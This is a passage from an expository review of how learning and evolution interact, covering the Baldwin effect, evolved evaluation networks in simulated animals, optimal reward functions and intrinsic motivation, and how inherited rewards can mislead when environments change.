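
| Right fruit | Innate preference for it at the start | After selection without learning | After selection with learning |
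|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

Learning sped up the evolution of a preference for pineapple but slowed it for orange. Paenke and colleagues suggest that learning helps most when the innate preference is near the middle. A fly with a strong preference for the wrong fruit rarely tries the other, and a fly that already prefers the right one has little left to learn. If so, the gain function was still rising for the flies selected for pineapple, which started at a 42% preference for it, and already falling for those selected for orange, which started at 58%. Simulated flies with this kind of gain function reproduced the pattern, but this is weak support for the explanation because the researchers chose the function to fit these results.

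Paenke and colleagues call the experiment the first biological demonstration of the Baldwin effect. Five years later, Santos and colleagues still saw no clear empirical evidence for it. The pineapple result does fit Baldwin's second step, since a preference that flies could learn became innate sooner. But the flies didn't need learning to survive, so the experiment didn't test the first step.

### Learning part of a skill can bring back the rest

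In these models, each thing an animal learns is separate from the others. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (Stone, 2007) examines what happens when the parts of a skill share connections. In an earlier experiment by Stone and colleagues, people learned the positions of letters on an unusual keyboard and then partly forgot them. Relearning some of the letters also improved their memory of the others.

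To see why, suppose the forager has learned weights of 0.6 for redness and 0.4 for softness, and forgetting then lowers both by 0.3. It now expects 0.4 from a soft red fruit and 0.3 from a hard red one. If it eats only soft red fruit until it again expects 1, the error-correcting rule raises both weights by 0.3. Its expectation for hard red fruit also returns to 0.6, even though it ate none while relearning. Forgetting seldom changes the weights this evenly, so recovery is usually partial, and relearning some memories occasionally makes the others worse. In networks of this type, the probability that relearning improves the other memories approaches 1 as the number of connections grows.

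A newborn can benefit in the same way if it inherits weights like those of an animal that once knew the skill and partly forgot it. Stone tested whether such weights would evolve in populations of 1,000 networks, each with 20 connections. The networks had to respond correctly to 20 inputs, but they practised only ten of them, the same ten in every generation. Fitness depended mainly on all 20 responses after practice and slightly on the responses at birth. Nearly correct answers counted almost as failures.

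After about 30 generations, practising ten responses made the other ten almost perfect. When Stone changed the inputs so that practice on one set could not affect the other, the unpractised responses took about 60 generations to become nearly as good. Populations without learning improved even more slowly. The shared connections also made responses at birth improve faster. Evolution was slowest when the practised set changed every generation. This suggests that learning alone was not enough, and that the relationship between the two sets had to be stable.

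Stone hesitates to call this a clear case of the Baldwin effect. When responses at birth counted for more, they became innate faster, but selection did less to improve the benefit from practice. The networks were very simple and received the correct answer for everything they practised, so the figures of 30 and 60 generations can't be applied to animals.

### Bodies that make learning easier

Selection can also make a behaviour easier to learn by changing the body. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (Gupta et al., 2021) reports a simulation in which animals inherited the shape of their bodies but had to learn to control them from scratch, by reinforcement learning. Selection depended on how well they performed after training, with no separate reward for learning quickly. Later generations still learned faster, because their bodies were more stable and used less energy. They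 learned early in life behaviour that their early ancestors had mastered only late in life.

Gupta and colleagues called this a morphological Baldwin effect, meaning one that acts through the shape of the body. One possible explanation is that an animal that is slow to learn to walk is more likely to die young. In the simulation, limited training time probably had a similar effect, because an animal with an awkward body had learned less by the time its performance counted. In 2022, members of the group trained a single network that could control many bodies of this kind, including some not used in training. An animal that started with such a controller would have less to learn, even if its body were hard to control.

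### Inheriting a behaviour or a readiness to learn it

None of these evolved bodies could walk without training. Their descendants inherited a readiness to learn to walk rather than the behaviour itself. Biologists drew this distinction in Baldwin's time. According to Radick, the zoologist Edwin Ray Lankester argued that animals inherit "educability" as well as instincts. Morgan's experiments with newborn chicks show both. An untrained chick offered two kinds of caterpillar, one of which tasted bad, pecked at both. At the next meal it took only the good kind. It had inherited the pecking and the ability to connect a caterpillar's look with its taste, but it had to learn which caterpillars to avoid.

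Researchers can tell an inherited behaviour from an inherited tendency to learn it by withholding the relevant experience. The fostering experiment did this with oldfield mice, which had inherited the behaviour itself. A chick that had never tasted the bad caterpillar, by contrast, would keep pecking at it. Mayley thinks it more plausible that people inherit a tendency to acquire a structured language than that genes could specify English, even if English never changed.

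In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the population became able to learn the solution within about 20 generations, but individuals usually never came to be born with it. Inheriting the ability to learn also makes it easier to adapt if the solution changes. If the correct setting of one connection were reversed, an individual with all 20 genes fixed at the original correct settings could never succeed, whereas one with a learnable gene at that position would need no genetic change.

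## How goals that guide learning can evolve

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, a learner kept the right settings once it found them, but only because the program detected that they were right. A real animal has to judge for itself whether a change in its behaviour was an improvement. Baldwin took this ability for granted, calling it a "fact of physiology" that animals prolong beneficial stimulation and break off harmful stimulation. Batali and Grundy object that the ability must itself have evolved.

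### Why at least one evaluation must be inherited

The forager repeats a climb because it leads to red fruit, and it values red fruit because the fruit tasted sweet. If it had also learned to like sweetness, another evaluation would have had to guide that learning. The chain can therefore end only in an evaluation that the forager inherited.

Selection favours accurate inherited evaluations, because an animal that likes harmful things will tend to seek them out and leave fewer offspring. But we can't tell from this argument how strong that selection is, or whether it is enough to produce a useful evaluation from a random start.

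### Whether learning to predict avoids the problem

Learning to predict seems to need no judgement of good or bad. In Nolfi and colleagues' simulation of animals searching a grid for food, each animal learned to predict what its sensors would register after its next move. The sensors supplied the correct answer one step later.

Nolfi and Floreano describe how this affected foraging. Each network received the distance and angle of the nearest food, along with the move the animal was about to make. Seven inner nodes processed this information and fed two sets of outputs, one for the prediction and one for the next move. Learning changed the connections from the inputs to the inner nodes and from the inner nodes to the prediction outputs, but it didn't change the connections from the inner nodes to the move outputs. It could therefore alter the animal's movements only by changing how the inner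 nodes responded.

After a few generations, animals that learned to predict also became better at finding food during their lives. Populations that learned this way improved faster and reached higher fitness than those that didn't. Learning can therefore help an animal even if nothing in its nervous system scores outcomes as good or bad.

But the animals still inherited a standard for improvement, which was smaller prediction error. By that standard, correctly predicting an empty square counts as much as correctly predicting a meal, so the standard can't make an animal prefer the meal. Selection supplied that preference by favouring animals whose inherited connections happened to turn better prediction into better foraging. Nolfi and Floreano also report similar benefits when the learned task was clearly unrelated to the one that determined fitness, so the animals may not have benefited from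 the predictions themselves. An animal that learns by prediction doesn't need to inherit a way to evaluate outcomes during learning, but it must still inherit something that directs how it uses its predictions.

### Evolving goals without a fitness score

Ackley and Littman asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, describes the world they built, a grid with food, predators and hiding places. An animal died if its energy fell too low or a predator caught it. An animal with enough energy could reproduce by copying its genome, with occasional mutations. Two animals near each other could also combine their genomes. The program never calculated a fitness score, so how much an animal reproduced depended only on what happened to it in the world.

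Each animal had two networks, both of which took in what the animal could see and its internal condition. The action network chose one of four moves, and the evaluation network produced a single number for how good the situation was. The genome encoded 84 connection weights with four bits each, or 336 bits in all. It fixed the evaluation weights for life but set only the starting values of the action weights.

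At every step, the animal compared its current evaluation with the previous one:

reinforcement = *V*(situation now) − *V*(situation one step ago)

*V* is the output of the evaluation network. If *V* had risen, learning made the animal more likely to repeat its last move in a similar situation, and if *V* had fallen, less likely.

Suppose the forager's evaluation network gives 0.2 to a situation with no fruit in sight and 0.7 to one with fruit nearby. A step that brings fruit into view produces a reinforcement of 0.5, the difference between the two, so the animal learns to approach fruit before it has tasted any. Being near fruit is a primary reward because the animal inherits the evaluation and cannot change it, whereas in Q-learning being near fruit would become rewarding only after it had led to a meal.

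### Learning and evolution, together and apart

Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of population: those with both learning and evolution, learning only, evolution only, fixed random weights, and animals that moved at random. They ran each kind 100 times, and each run ended when every animal had died or a million time steps had passed.

Populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest on average, followed closely by those with only learning. About 60% of the populations with only evolution were extinct by roughly 1,500 time steps, and Mitchell notes that they did little better than populations with fixed random weights. Both of these groups did considerably worse than animals that moved at random, perhaps because an animal with a poor action network keeps repeating the same mistake, while a wandering animal eventually finds food.

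Ackley and Littman suggested that a good evaluation is easier to produce than a good set of actions. "Being near food is good" is a single preference, but an animal that acts on it without learning needs a different response for food to the north, south, east and west. In the learning-only populations, some animals probably started with a useful evaluation network by chance and then learned actions that suited it.

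The comparison is strong evidence that an inherited goal is useful, but weaker evidence that selection can produce one, because the learning-only populations did almost as well with evaluation networks that selection had never improved.

### How the inherited goals and behaviours changed

Better evidence about selection comes from one successful population that Ackley and Littman ran far beyond the original limit. They measured how quickly different genes changed. Mutation affected all genes equally, so if a gene stayed nearly constant, animals with altered versions of it must have been dying or failing to breed. The genome included genes with no function for comparison.

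Over the whole run, the functionless genes changed fastest, as expected. The genes for evaluating food changed more slowly, and those for food-related actions changed slowest. During the first 600,000 time steps, however, the evaluation genes were the most stable.

Ackley and Littman interpreted this reversal as a Baldwin effect. At first, animals had to learn to approach food, so any mutation that removed the goal of being near food was very harmful. Later generations approached food from birth, so losing this goal did less harm, and selection acted more strongly on the inborn behavior.

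Mitchell finds this a more convincing demonstration of the Baldwin effect than Hinton and Nowlan's, because these genes affected behaviour only indirectly, through the weights of neural networks. But the gene measurements come from a single run. Mitchell and Forrest also note in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (1993) that nobody had fully analysed the effect or determined its strength.

### Whether "health" and "energy" gave the answer away

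Batali and Grundy objected that the evaluation network received the animal's health and energy as inputs. This could explain why good evaluations were so easy to find. A positive weight on energy is already a usable goal, because it rewards every move that raises energy. Many animals would have such a weight even in a population with random weights.

Real animals also have internal signals, such as hunger and pain, so the inputs are plausible. But those signals evolved too, so a simulation that supplies them skips part of the problem of discovering which of the many things an animal can sense are relevant to reproduction.

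Batali and Grundy therefore built worlds without such hints. Each world had 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, and an animal sensed its current state only as four binary digits, such as 0101 for state 5. Nothing marked any digit as belonging to the animal's body or as important for fitness. The animal chose one of four actions, numbered 0 to 3, which took it to another state. The new state added −1, 0 or +1 to the animal's fitness total, but the animal never received that number.

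| World | What an action does | Value of the new state |
|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | Reverses one of the four digits | +1 with two 1s, 0 with fewer, −1 with more |
| Mod-inc | Adds the action's number to the state's number | +1, 0 or −1, depending on the remainder after division by 3 |
| Small-world | Moves one, two or three states ahead, depending on the current state and the action | +1 if the last two digits are 00, −1 if they are 01, otherwise 0 |

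In mod-inc and small-world, the numbering starts again at 0 after 15.

### An inherited evaluation in three worlds

In the simplest design, animals that could not learn had one network that converted the state into an action. Animals that could learn had an action network and an evaluation network, as in Ackley and Littman's simulation, but the evaluation network saw only the four digits of the new state. If its output was above 0.5, learning made the last action more likely in the previous state; otherwise, learning pushed the action network towards the opposite output.

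The learners also needed to try different actions. The program treated each output of the action network, *o*, as a probability of producing a 1:

probability of 1 = *o*⁵ / (*o*⁵ + (1 − *o*)⁵)

An output of 0.5 gave a random choice, and an output of 0.6 gave a 1 with probability 0.88. As learning moved the outputs towards 0 or 1, the animal explored less.

Each population had 60 animals with random starting weights. Animals with higher average fitness per action were more likely to become parents, and offspring inherited the weights their parents had been born with, usually with mutations. Learners had 100 or 500 rounds of experience, each covering all 16 states. Mistakes made while learning lowered a learner's average fitness, so a learner that ended up behaving as well as a well-adapted innate animal would still have a lower average. The figures below are average fitness at generation 200,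 over ten runs for each combination.

| World | No learning | 100 rounds of learning | 500 rounds of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.685 | 0.598 | 0.627 |
| Mod-inc | 0.447 | 0.461 | 0.499 |
| Small-world | 0.441 | 0.576 | 0.632 |

Learning clearly helped only in small-world. In count-flip, 100 rounds of learning slightly reduced fitness, while 500 rounds made no statistically significant difference compared with no learning. The differences in mod-inc were also not statistically significant.

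The evolved evaluations followed the same pattern. Batali and Grundy measured the correlation between the evaluation network's outputs and the true values of the states, where 1 is perfect agreement. With 100 rounds of learning, the correlation reached just over 0.7 in small-world, but only about 0.4 in mod-inc and 0.25 in count-flip. Five times as much learning did not raise the correlation further.

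### When a goal is easier to inherit than a behaviour

To explain the differences, Batali and Grundy defined three measures of difficulty. Fitness difficulty is high when states that look alike have different values. They calculated it by comparing every pair of states and dividing the difference in value by the number of digits that differ. Physics difficulty is high when different actions in the same state lead to states that look very different. Action difficulty is high when the choice of action greatly affects the value of the next state.

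| Measure | Count-flip | Mod-inc | Small-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness difficulty | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Physics difficulty | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Action difficulty | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

Without learning, selection has to find the right action for every state. When animals can learn, selection finds which states are good, and each animal learns which actions lead to them. This division helps only if the two tasks together are easier than finding every action by selection alone.

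In small-world, it is easier to encode how good a state is than which action to take. A simple network can tell whether a state is good from the last two digits of its binary number. The right action also depends on the remainder after dividing that number by 3, which is difficult to work out from binary digits. An animal can therefore inherit the evaluation and learn from experience which actions to take.

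In count-flip, a short rule produces good behaviour by turning a 0 into a 1 when there are few 1s and a 1 into a 0 when there are many. An evaluation network would also have to count the 1s, so inheriting a goal is no easier than inheriting the behaviour, and an animal that inherits the goal still has to spend time learning.

The difficulty measures explain the result in mod-inc less well. Fitness difficulty there is 65% of action difficulty, which is much closer to the 58% in small-world than to the 97% in count-flip. The rules of the world explain the result better, because both the value of a state and nearly every correct action in mod-inc depend on the remainder after division by 3. A network that could evaluate states would therefore already have solved the hard part of choosing an action.

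Even within the same world, the benefit of learning also depended on how the animals chose actions. In another design, a network scored all four actions and the animal took the highest-scoring one. Without learning, these animals reached a fitness of 0.536 in small-world. With 500 rounds of learning, in which the network learned to predict the output of an inherited evaluation network, they reached 0.545, which was not a significant improvement. In count-flip, the same amount of learning reduced their fitness from 0.771 to 0.616.

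### From a useless evaluation to an innate skill

In the first generation of small-world, learning did not improve the animals' behaviour because their evaluation networks were random. By generation 20, animals improved during their lives. Later generations improved more and also behaved better before any learning. In the design that scored all four actions, newborns in generation 400 outperformed animals from generation 20 that had completed 100 rounds of learning.

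An inherited evaluation thus made learning useful, and pressure to spend less time learning then made the behaviour more innate. Batali and Grundy tested how much the inherited behaviour mattered by giving every newborn random action weights while letting it inherit its evaluation network. Animals of the simplest design did significantly worse, although their evaluations became about as accurate as before.

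In the design that scored all four actions, fitness fell even more, but the evaluations became more accurate than in animals that could inherit their behaviour. Without innate skills, animals depended more on their goals, so selection on the goals was stronger. This fits Ackley and Littman's long run, where selection on the evaluation genes seemed to weaken once animals approached food from birth.

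These results answer the objection about health and energy, at least for simple goals, because selection turned a useless evaluation into a useful one when the animals received only four unlabelled digits. But the slow start suggests that the extra inputs in Ackley and Littman's simulation made the task easier, although the two worlds differ in many other ways.

Ackley and Littman's simulation used no fitness score but supplied informative inputs. Batali and Grundy left out such inputs, but their program calculated each animal's fitness. Their worlds were also small and simple enough that animals could sense everything about the current state, and the same action in the same state always had the same result. An animal that must pick out a few relevant signals from thousands of unreliable ones has a much harder problem.

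### How a distorted evaluation can help

Even in small-world, the evolved evaluations were not accurate. Batali and Grundy examined one learner from generation 200. Its evaluation network gave outputs near 1 for the four states worth +1 and low outputs for the four worth −1, but it also gave high outputs for states 2, 10 and 14, which were each worth 0.

Apart from state 6, the network rated even-numbered states high and odd-numbered ones low, so it relied mostly on the last digit. In small-world, even states are worth +1 or 0 and odd states −1 or 0. That digit is therefore enough to separate every good state from every bad one, although it implies the wrong values for the neutral states.

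These errors helped the animal in state 12, from which it cannot reach any state worth +1. Two of its actions lead to state 13, worth −1, and the other two lead to states 14 and 15, both worth 0. Because the evaluation network overrated state 14, the animal learned to go there instead of to state 13. If the network had given high ratings only to states worth +1, all four actions would have counted as failures, and the animal could not have learned to tell the harmless ones from the harmful ones.

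The same errors also made the animal miss opportunities. From state 7 it usually went to state 10 when it could have reached state 8, worth +1, and from state 11 it usually went to state 14 when it could have reached state 12, also worth +1. Its evaluation network overrated states 10 and 14. In every other state where an action worth +1 was available, the animal usually chose one.

The learning rule explains part of this result. It depended only on whether the output was above or below 0.5, so it treated each neutral state as either a success or a failure. A rule that could use the full range of outputs might benefit more from an accurate evaluation. Batali and Grundy also suggest that overrating some states helps because the animal visits them more often and learns more about them. But their learners experienced every state in each round, so it isn't clear how much the evaluation could have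 influenced what they encountered.

### Two networks that adapted to each other's errors

In a third design, the animal learned to predict which state each action would lead to. An inherited evaluation network scored these states, and the animal usually took the action whose predicted state scored highest. Prediction clearly needed an inherited goal here, because predictions alone would have given the animal no basis for choosing among actions.

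For these animals too, learning improved fitness only in small-world, where 500 rounds raised it from 0.383 to 0.545. Their predictions became slightly less accurate over the generations even as fitness rose, although they received the correct next state after every action.

In one such animal, the first digit of every prediction was 1, whatever the true next state was, and learning didn't correct this. The error reduced the number of possible predictions from 16 to eight, but in small-world, states that differ only in the first digit have the same value. The evaluation network therefore needed suitable scores for only eight states.

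Other errors cancelled out. In state 1, action 1 leads to state 4, which is worth +1. The animal predicted that it would lead to state 8, but its evaluation network gave state 8 one of its two highest scores, so it chose the right action anyway.

Batali and Grundy attribute this to the order in which the networks evolved. The first evaluation networks were random, so accurate predictions gave no advantage. Selection favoured any combination of wrong predictions and wrong scores that produced good actions. Later evaluation networks adapted to the distorted predictions they received, so a more accurate prediction could then have made behaviour worse.

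They saw no benefit from accurate representations in any of their worlds. That conclusion rests partly on close examination of individual animals, and it may not hold where conditions change, because errors that cancel out in one world may not cancel out in another. Still, it shows that selection rewards the behaviour an evaluation produces rather than the evaluation's accuracy. Singh and colleagues formalise this point by asking which reward function gives the highest fitness.

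### Other inherited teachers

Two earlier simulations also let selection create the signal that guides learning. One, by Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller (1991), used simulated animals whose networks had only three nodes each. The animals evolved to detect features of their surroundings that were correlated with fitness, and they learned successfully. According to Batali and Grundy, the animals' use of the internal signal had a U-shaped relationship to its accuracy. They also point out that the task closely matched the tiny network, which makes it hard to know how far the result generalizes.

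Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi (1993) gave their networks extra nodes that generated teaching signals. An evaluation network produces a score, from which the animal learns only whether its last action was good or bad. A teaching node produces a target for the action itself, so the network can learn with the forager's error-correcting rule. These animals had to produce their own targets, unlike Chalmers's networks, which learned from targets the experimenter supplied. Nolfi and Floreano describe the general idea as turning sensory information, which contains no instructions about how to behave, into a signal that can train the network.

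An animal that could inherit the right target could also inherit the right action, which raises the question of why it would need to learn. The evolved signals suggest that the targets were not just copies of the right actions. Batali and Grundy describe the signals as unpredictable but still useful, like the distorted evaluations in their own simulations. The behaviour learned from these signals also gradually became innate.

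## Why the best inherited reward can differ from fitness

In Batali and Grundy's simulation, one animal avoided a harmful state partly because its inherited evaluation overrated a neutral state. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked more generally which reward function gives a learner the highest fitness. Singh and colleagues developed the answer further in 2010.

### The optimal reward function

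Their method holds the learner constant, varies only its reward function and compares the resulting fitness:

best *r* = the *r* in *R* with the highest average *F*(*h*), with *E* drawn from *P* and *h* from the life of *A*(*r*) in *E*

Here *A* is the learner, including its learning rule, learning parameters and senses, and *A*(*r*) is the same learner with reward function *r*. *R* is the set of reward functions the learner could have. *P* gives the probability that the learner is born into each environment *E*. As before, *h* is the history of one life and *F*(*h*) is the resulting fitness.

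One member of *R* is the fitness-based reward, which gives reward exactly when fitness rises, so that total reward over a lifetime equals fitness. If fitness is the number of offspring, the learner receives 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times. Because this function belongs to *R*, the best function in *R* must give an average fitness at least as high.

This guarantee applies only to the average over *P*, so the best reward may do worse than the fitness-based one in a particular environment. The guarantee also doesn't cover environments outside *P*. The argument assumes that the learner could detect its own fitness. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes such a reward for simulated agents, which would receive 1 for every related genotype alive, weighted by its similarity to their own. An animal cannot sense how many of its relatives are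 alive, so its inherited reward has to depend on substitutes such as sweetness.

The best reward for an animal can also change when only the other animals change. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when many agents learn at once, the behaviour of some affects the fitness of others, so the best reward for each keeps shifting.

### Why a substitute can do better

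A learner given the fitness-based reward would eventually learn the fittest behaviour if it had unlimited time, an unchanging environment, and good enough senses and a good enough learning rule. But animals have short lives, and the opportunities they miss while learning reduce their fitness.

Suppose the forager learns by Q-learning and its only reward lies ten moves from its nest. Its first successful trip raises the estimated value of only the last move. The next trip raises the value of the move before that, so the first move's value doesn't rise until the tenth trip. With an extra reward halfway along the path, it would rise on the fifth. Offspring arrive long after the meals that made them possible, so a forager that found only offspring rewarding might die before it learned what to eat.

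Engineers sometimes add "shaping" rewards, which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Singh and colleagues explain that these rewards amount to giving the learner different starting estimates, which experience later overwrites. Shaping can therefore help a learner that is merely slow, but not one that lacks the senses or memory to carry out the best behaviour, because such a learner may need a lasting change in what it pursues.

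### A reward for water

The 2009 paper illustrates this with a learner that lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating added 1 to its fitness and drinking added nothing, but the learner could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. With the best one, a hungry learner received −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if not, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. Some functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that learners drank too much and ate too little.

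Only the locations of food and water differed between environments, so the best inherited reward could reflect the usefulness of water, even though water never counted towards fitness.

### A reward for opening boxes

Another experiment produced something closer to play. Singh and colleagues placed a learner on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Two boxes could be in any two of the four corners, which gave six possible environments. A closed box always contained food. When the learner opened a box, it stayed half-open for one step, and the learner had to eat the food during that step before it escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Each meal added 1 to fitness.

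The learner used Q-learning. Its reward could depend on whether it had just eaten and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, each with the best learning rate and amount of exploration they could find for it. In one version, the boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

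| Situation | Best reward, food throughout | Best reward, food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | 0.1 or 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.05 |

In both versions, a hungry learner got more reward for having just opened a box than for being in any other hungry state. When the boxes were empty for the first half of life, learners with the best reward opened them anyway and learned the route between them. As soon as food appeared, they ate at a nearly constant rate. Learners with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes led to food, so their rate of eating rose gradually.

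The best reward gave higher average lifetime fitness than the best fitness-based reward in both versions, and the 2009 paper reports that such differences would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Learners given the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes, which usually took less than the ten steps an open box needed on average to close. Learners given the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. With some other reward functions, learners kept both boxes open even more of the time but often failed to stop and eat.

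Even the best fitness-based reward suited this particular learner. It gave a small negative reward, such as −0.01, for being hungry. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.99, a learner that receives −0.01 at every step eventually values its situation at −0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −1. Untried actions still have their starting values near 0, so they look better and the learner tries them. A reward of 0 for being hungry doesn't encourage this exploration, and learners with that reward did much worse.

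The researchers let the reward depend on the boxes because they wanted to see whether a reward for playing with them would emerge. They also searched for rewards systematically instead of simulating mutation and selection. The experiment therefore shows that a reward for opening boxes can increase fitness, but not how easily selection would produce one.

### A reward for actions not tried recently

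In the second experiment in the 2010 paper, the learner could sense a worm only from the same square, a limitation that no amount of experience could remove. The learner lived for 10,000 steps on a 3 × 3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the learner ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random.

This learner counted what each action had led to in each situation and planned from those counts. It planned as if its current observation contained all the information it needed, so it kept no record of which corridors it had just found empty. After finding a worm somewhere, it predicted food there again.

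Its reward had two parts:

reward = *β*₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + *β*₂ × (1 − 1/*c*)

where *c* is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second part rewards actions it has not tried recently. Singh and colleagues searched for the best values of *β*₁ and *β*₂.

| Reward | *β*₁ | *β*₂ | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
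| None, so the learner moved at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the fitness-based reward, the learner typically ate one worm and then got stuck. Random movement was far better because it eventually led to the other corridors. The best reward produced a systematic search that never stopped. This reward was 0.49 for an action last taken two steps earlier and 0.97 for one last taken 50 steps earlier, but only 0.147 for eating, the one event that counted towards fitness. Without that small reward for eating, the learner would usually have left the worm uneaten.

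The reward didn't fully make up for the missing memory. On this grid, a searcher that remembered which corridors it had checked would get a worm about every nine steps, or roughly 1,150 in a lifetime.

### Curiosity and hunger on one continuum

Psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, which comes from a specific result such as food, from intrinsic motivation, which comes from the activity itself. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles with no external reward. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one.

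Singh and colleagues argue that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. Both come from primary rewards that selection favoured because they raised fitness, but some rewarded behaviours lead to reproduction more directly than others. Sex leads to offspring more directly than childhood play does, although both are only predictors of reproductive success. Eating seems different in the simulations because the researchers counted meals as fitness, but in nature it is also only a predictor.

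Hunger and curiosity both depend on the outside world and on the animal's internal state. The reward from food depends on how full the animal is, and the monkeys' interest depended on the puzzles. Still, many curiosity rewards rely on something internal, such as the worm-eater's record of its recent actions. Selection could favour such rewards because an animal has its memory in every environment, while a particular fruit may be missing from some.

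In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis describe another form of curiosity, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewards a learner for improving its predictions. Rewarding correct predictions instead would work badly, since the learner could collect the reward by staying where nothing ever happens.

The continuum describes why these rewards evolved, but not whether curiosity and hunger work the same way in the brain. They may differ in other ways, such as how quickly each fades once the animal has had enough.

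### When the environment changes

A reward that suits past environments can do harm in a new one. If food never returned to the boxes, a learner with the inherited reward would keep opening them all its life, because the reward is primary and would not fade when it stopped predicting food.

Laboratory rats provide an extreme example. Singh and colleagues note that animals with no unmet need will work hard for electrical stimulation of certain brain areas. In a 1965 experiment, Routtenberg and Lindy gave food-deprived rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they ate too little to stay alive.

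Signals in these reward pathways normally follow events such as eating, so an animal can use them as a guide to what to repeat. The electrode produces the signal without the event. Learning then makes matters worse, because the rat gets better at obtaining a signal that no longer has anything to do with survival. Few natural changes would mislead an animal this badly, because the electrode bypasses the senses.

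### Rewards that change from mother to offspring

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, created a similar mismatch in a simulation and tested a way to correct it. Simulated animals ate plants, mated, aged and died, and the program did not reset the world if they went extinct. They also collected coins, which were worthless but gave a reward of 0.3 each. Collecting coins was harmless when ten fell every ten seconds. With a constant 50 or more coins, the animals spent so much time collecting them that the population always died out.

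Bailey's method, Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation (RULE), lets a mother pass on altered rewards. Each animal inherits a coefficient for each source of reward, along with an expectation of how much reward that source should have brought by a given age. When it gives birth, it compares the two:

- If the source has brought more reward than expected, the offspring inherits a slightly higher coefficient and expectation.
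- If it has brought less, both are slightly lower.

On its own, this rule would only strengthen whatever mothers already did. Low coin rewards spread through selection, because animals that collected many coins passed on a higher coin reward but had fewer offspring.

Bailey then raised the supply of coins steadily from ten every ten seconds to more than 100. In some runs, genes for traits such as body size and lifespan could also evolve.

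| Rewards | Body traits | Populations surviving, slower rise | Populations surviving, faster rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed or evolving | 0% | 0% |
| Changed by RULE | Fixed | 80% | 83% |
| Changed by RULE | Evolving | 75% | 0% |

With fixed rewards, animals that kept learning lasted about 50% longer than animals that didn't, but all of them eventually died out. With RULE, the coin reward in surviving populations fell from 0.3 to about 0.03. The animals still picked up nearby coins but no longer neglected food or mates for them. RULE failed when coins increased quickly and bodies were also evolving. Bailey suggests that harmful variation in body traits shrank these populations before their rewards could adjust.

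In another test, coins gave energy and made reproduction more likely. The reward for coins rose to the maximum of 1, while the reward for food fell from 0.3 to 0.13 or less. The method could also bring a new reward into use. Animals that had never encountered coins started with a coin reward of almost zero. This reward stayed near zero if coins were useless and rose to 1 if they were beneficial.

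Bailey still supplied the list of seven reward sources, their starting values, the fixed penalty for pain and the rule for changing the other values. An animal could never come to value something that wasn't on the list. RULE also differs from genetic inheritance because a mother's experience changes what her offspring inherit, which makes it closer to culture than to the evolution of an inborn taste. All the animals also shared a single learned way of behaving, shaped by each one's experience, so a newborn started with everything the population had learned.

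### Goals that evolve without a fitness function

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, replaced the fixed list with reward functions written as short computer programs, each paired with a learner that trains on it. The system scores every learner on every reward in the population. A pair survives only if its learner does best on its own reward and beats random behaviour. One language model then uses the population to propose new goals, and a second writes them as programs.

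The goals became varied. With a simulated running body, some learners ran backwards, some crawled forwards close to the ground and others jumped on the spot. In a card environment without rules, early goals such as placing cards in ascending order gave way to patterns with equal spacing or prime numbers. At one point, a learner trained on a single goal was also the best at several others, which eliminated those goals until the language models proposed new ones.

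The final populations averaged 0.38 on a measure of how differently the learners performed across the population's goals, compared with 0.22 when the researchers removed the planning model. The behaviours were also useful for new tasks. A controller that switched between 15 of the trained learners practised ten new card tasks for 10,000 rounds. It won about 62% of comparisons with learners that had trained only on those tasks for 20,000 rounds, although the 10,000 rounds don't include the training that produced the 15 learners.

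The researchers fixed the environments, the learning procedure and the rule for survival, so only the reward programs could vary. They told the language models to write simple and interesting goals, and much of the variety probably came from these models. The backward runner, for example, began as a written suggestion for a "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop". In the card environment, the strongest of three language models produced by far the most diverse population.

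The system also lacks the function *F* from the optimal reward framework. Its search keeps a goal because a learner can master it, whether or not pursuing it would keep an animal alive. Habitats shows that a search can produce many learnable goals, but Bailey's simulation is better evidence of how survival shapes goals.

### Whether a theory of learning can take reward as given

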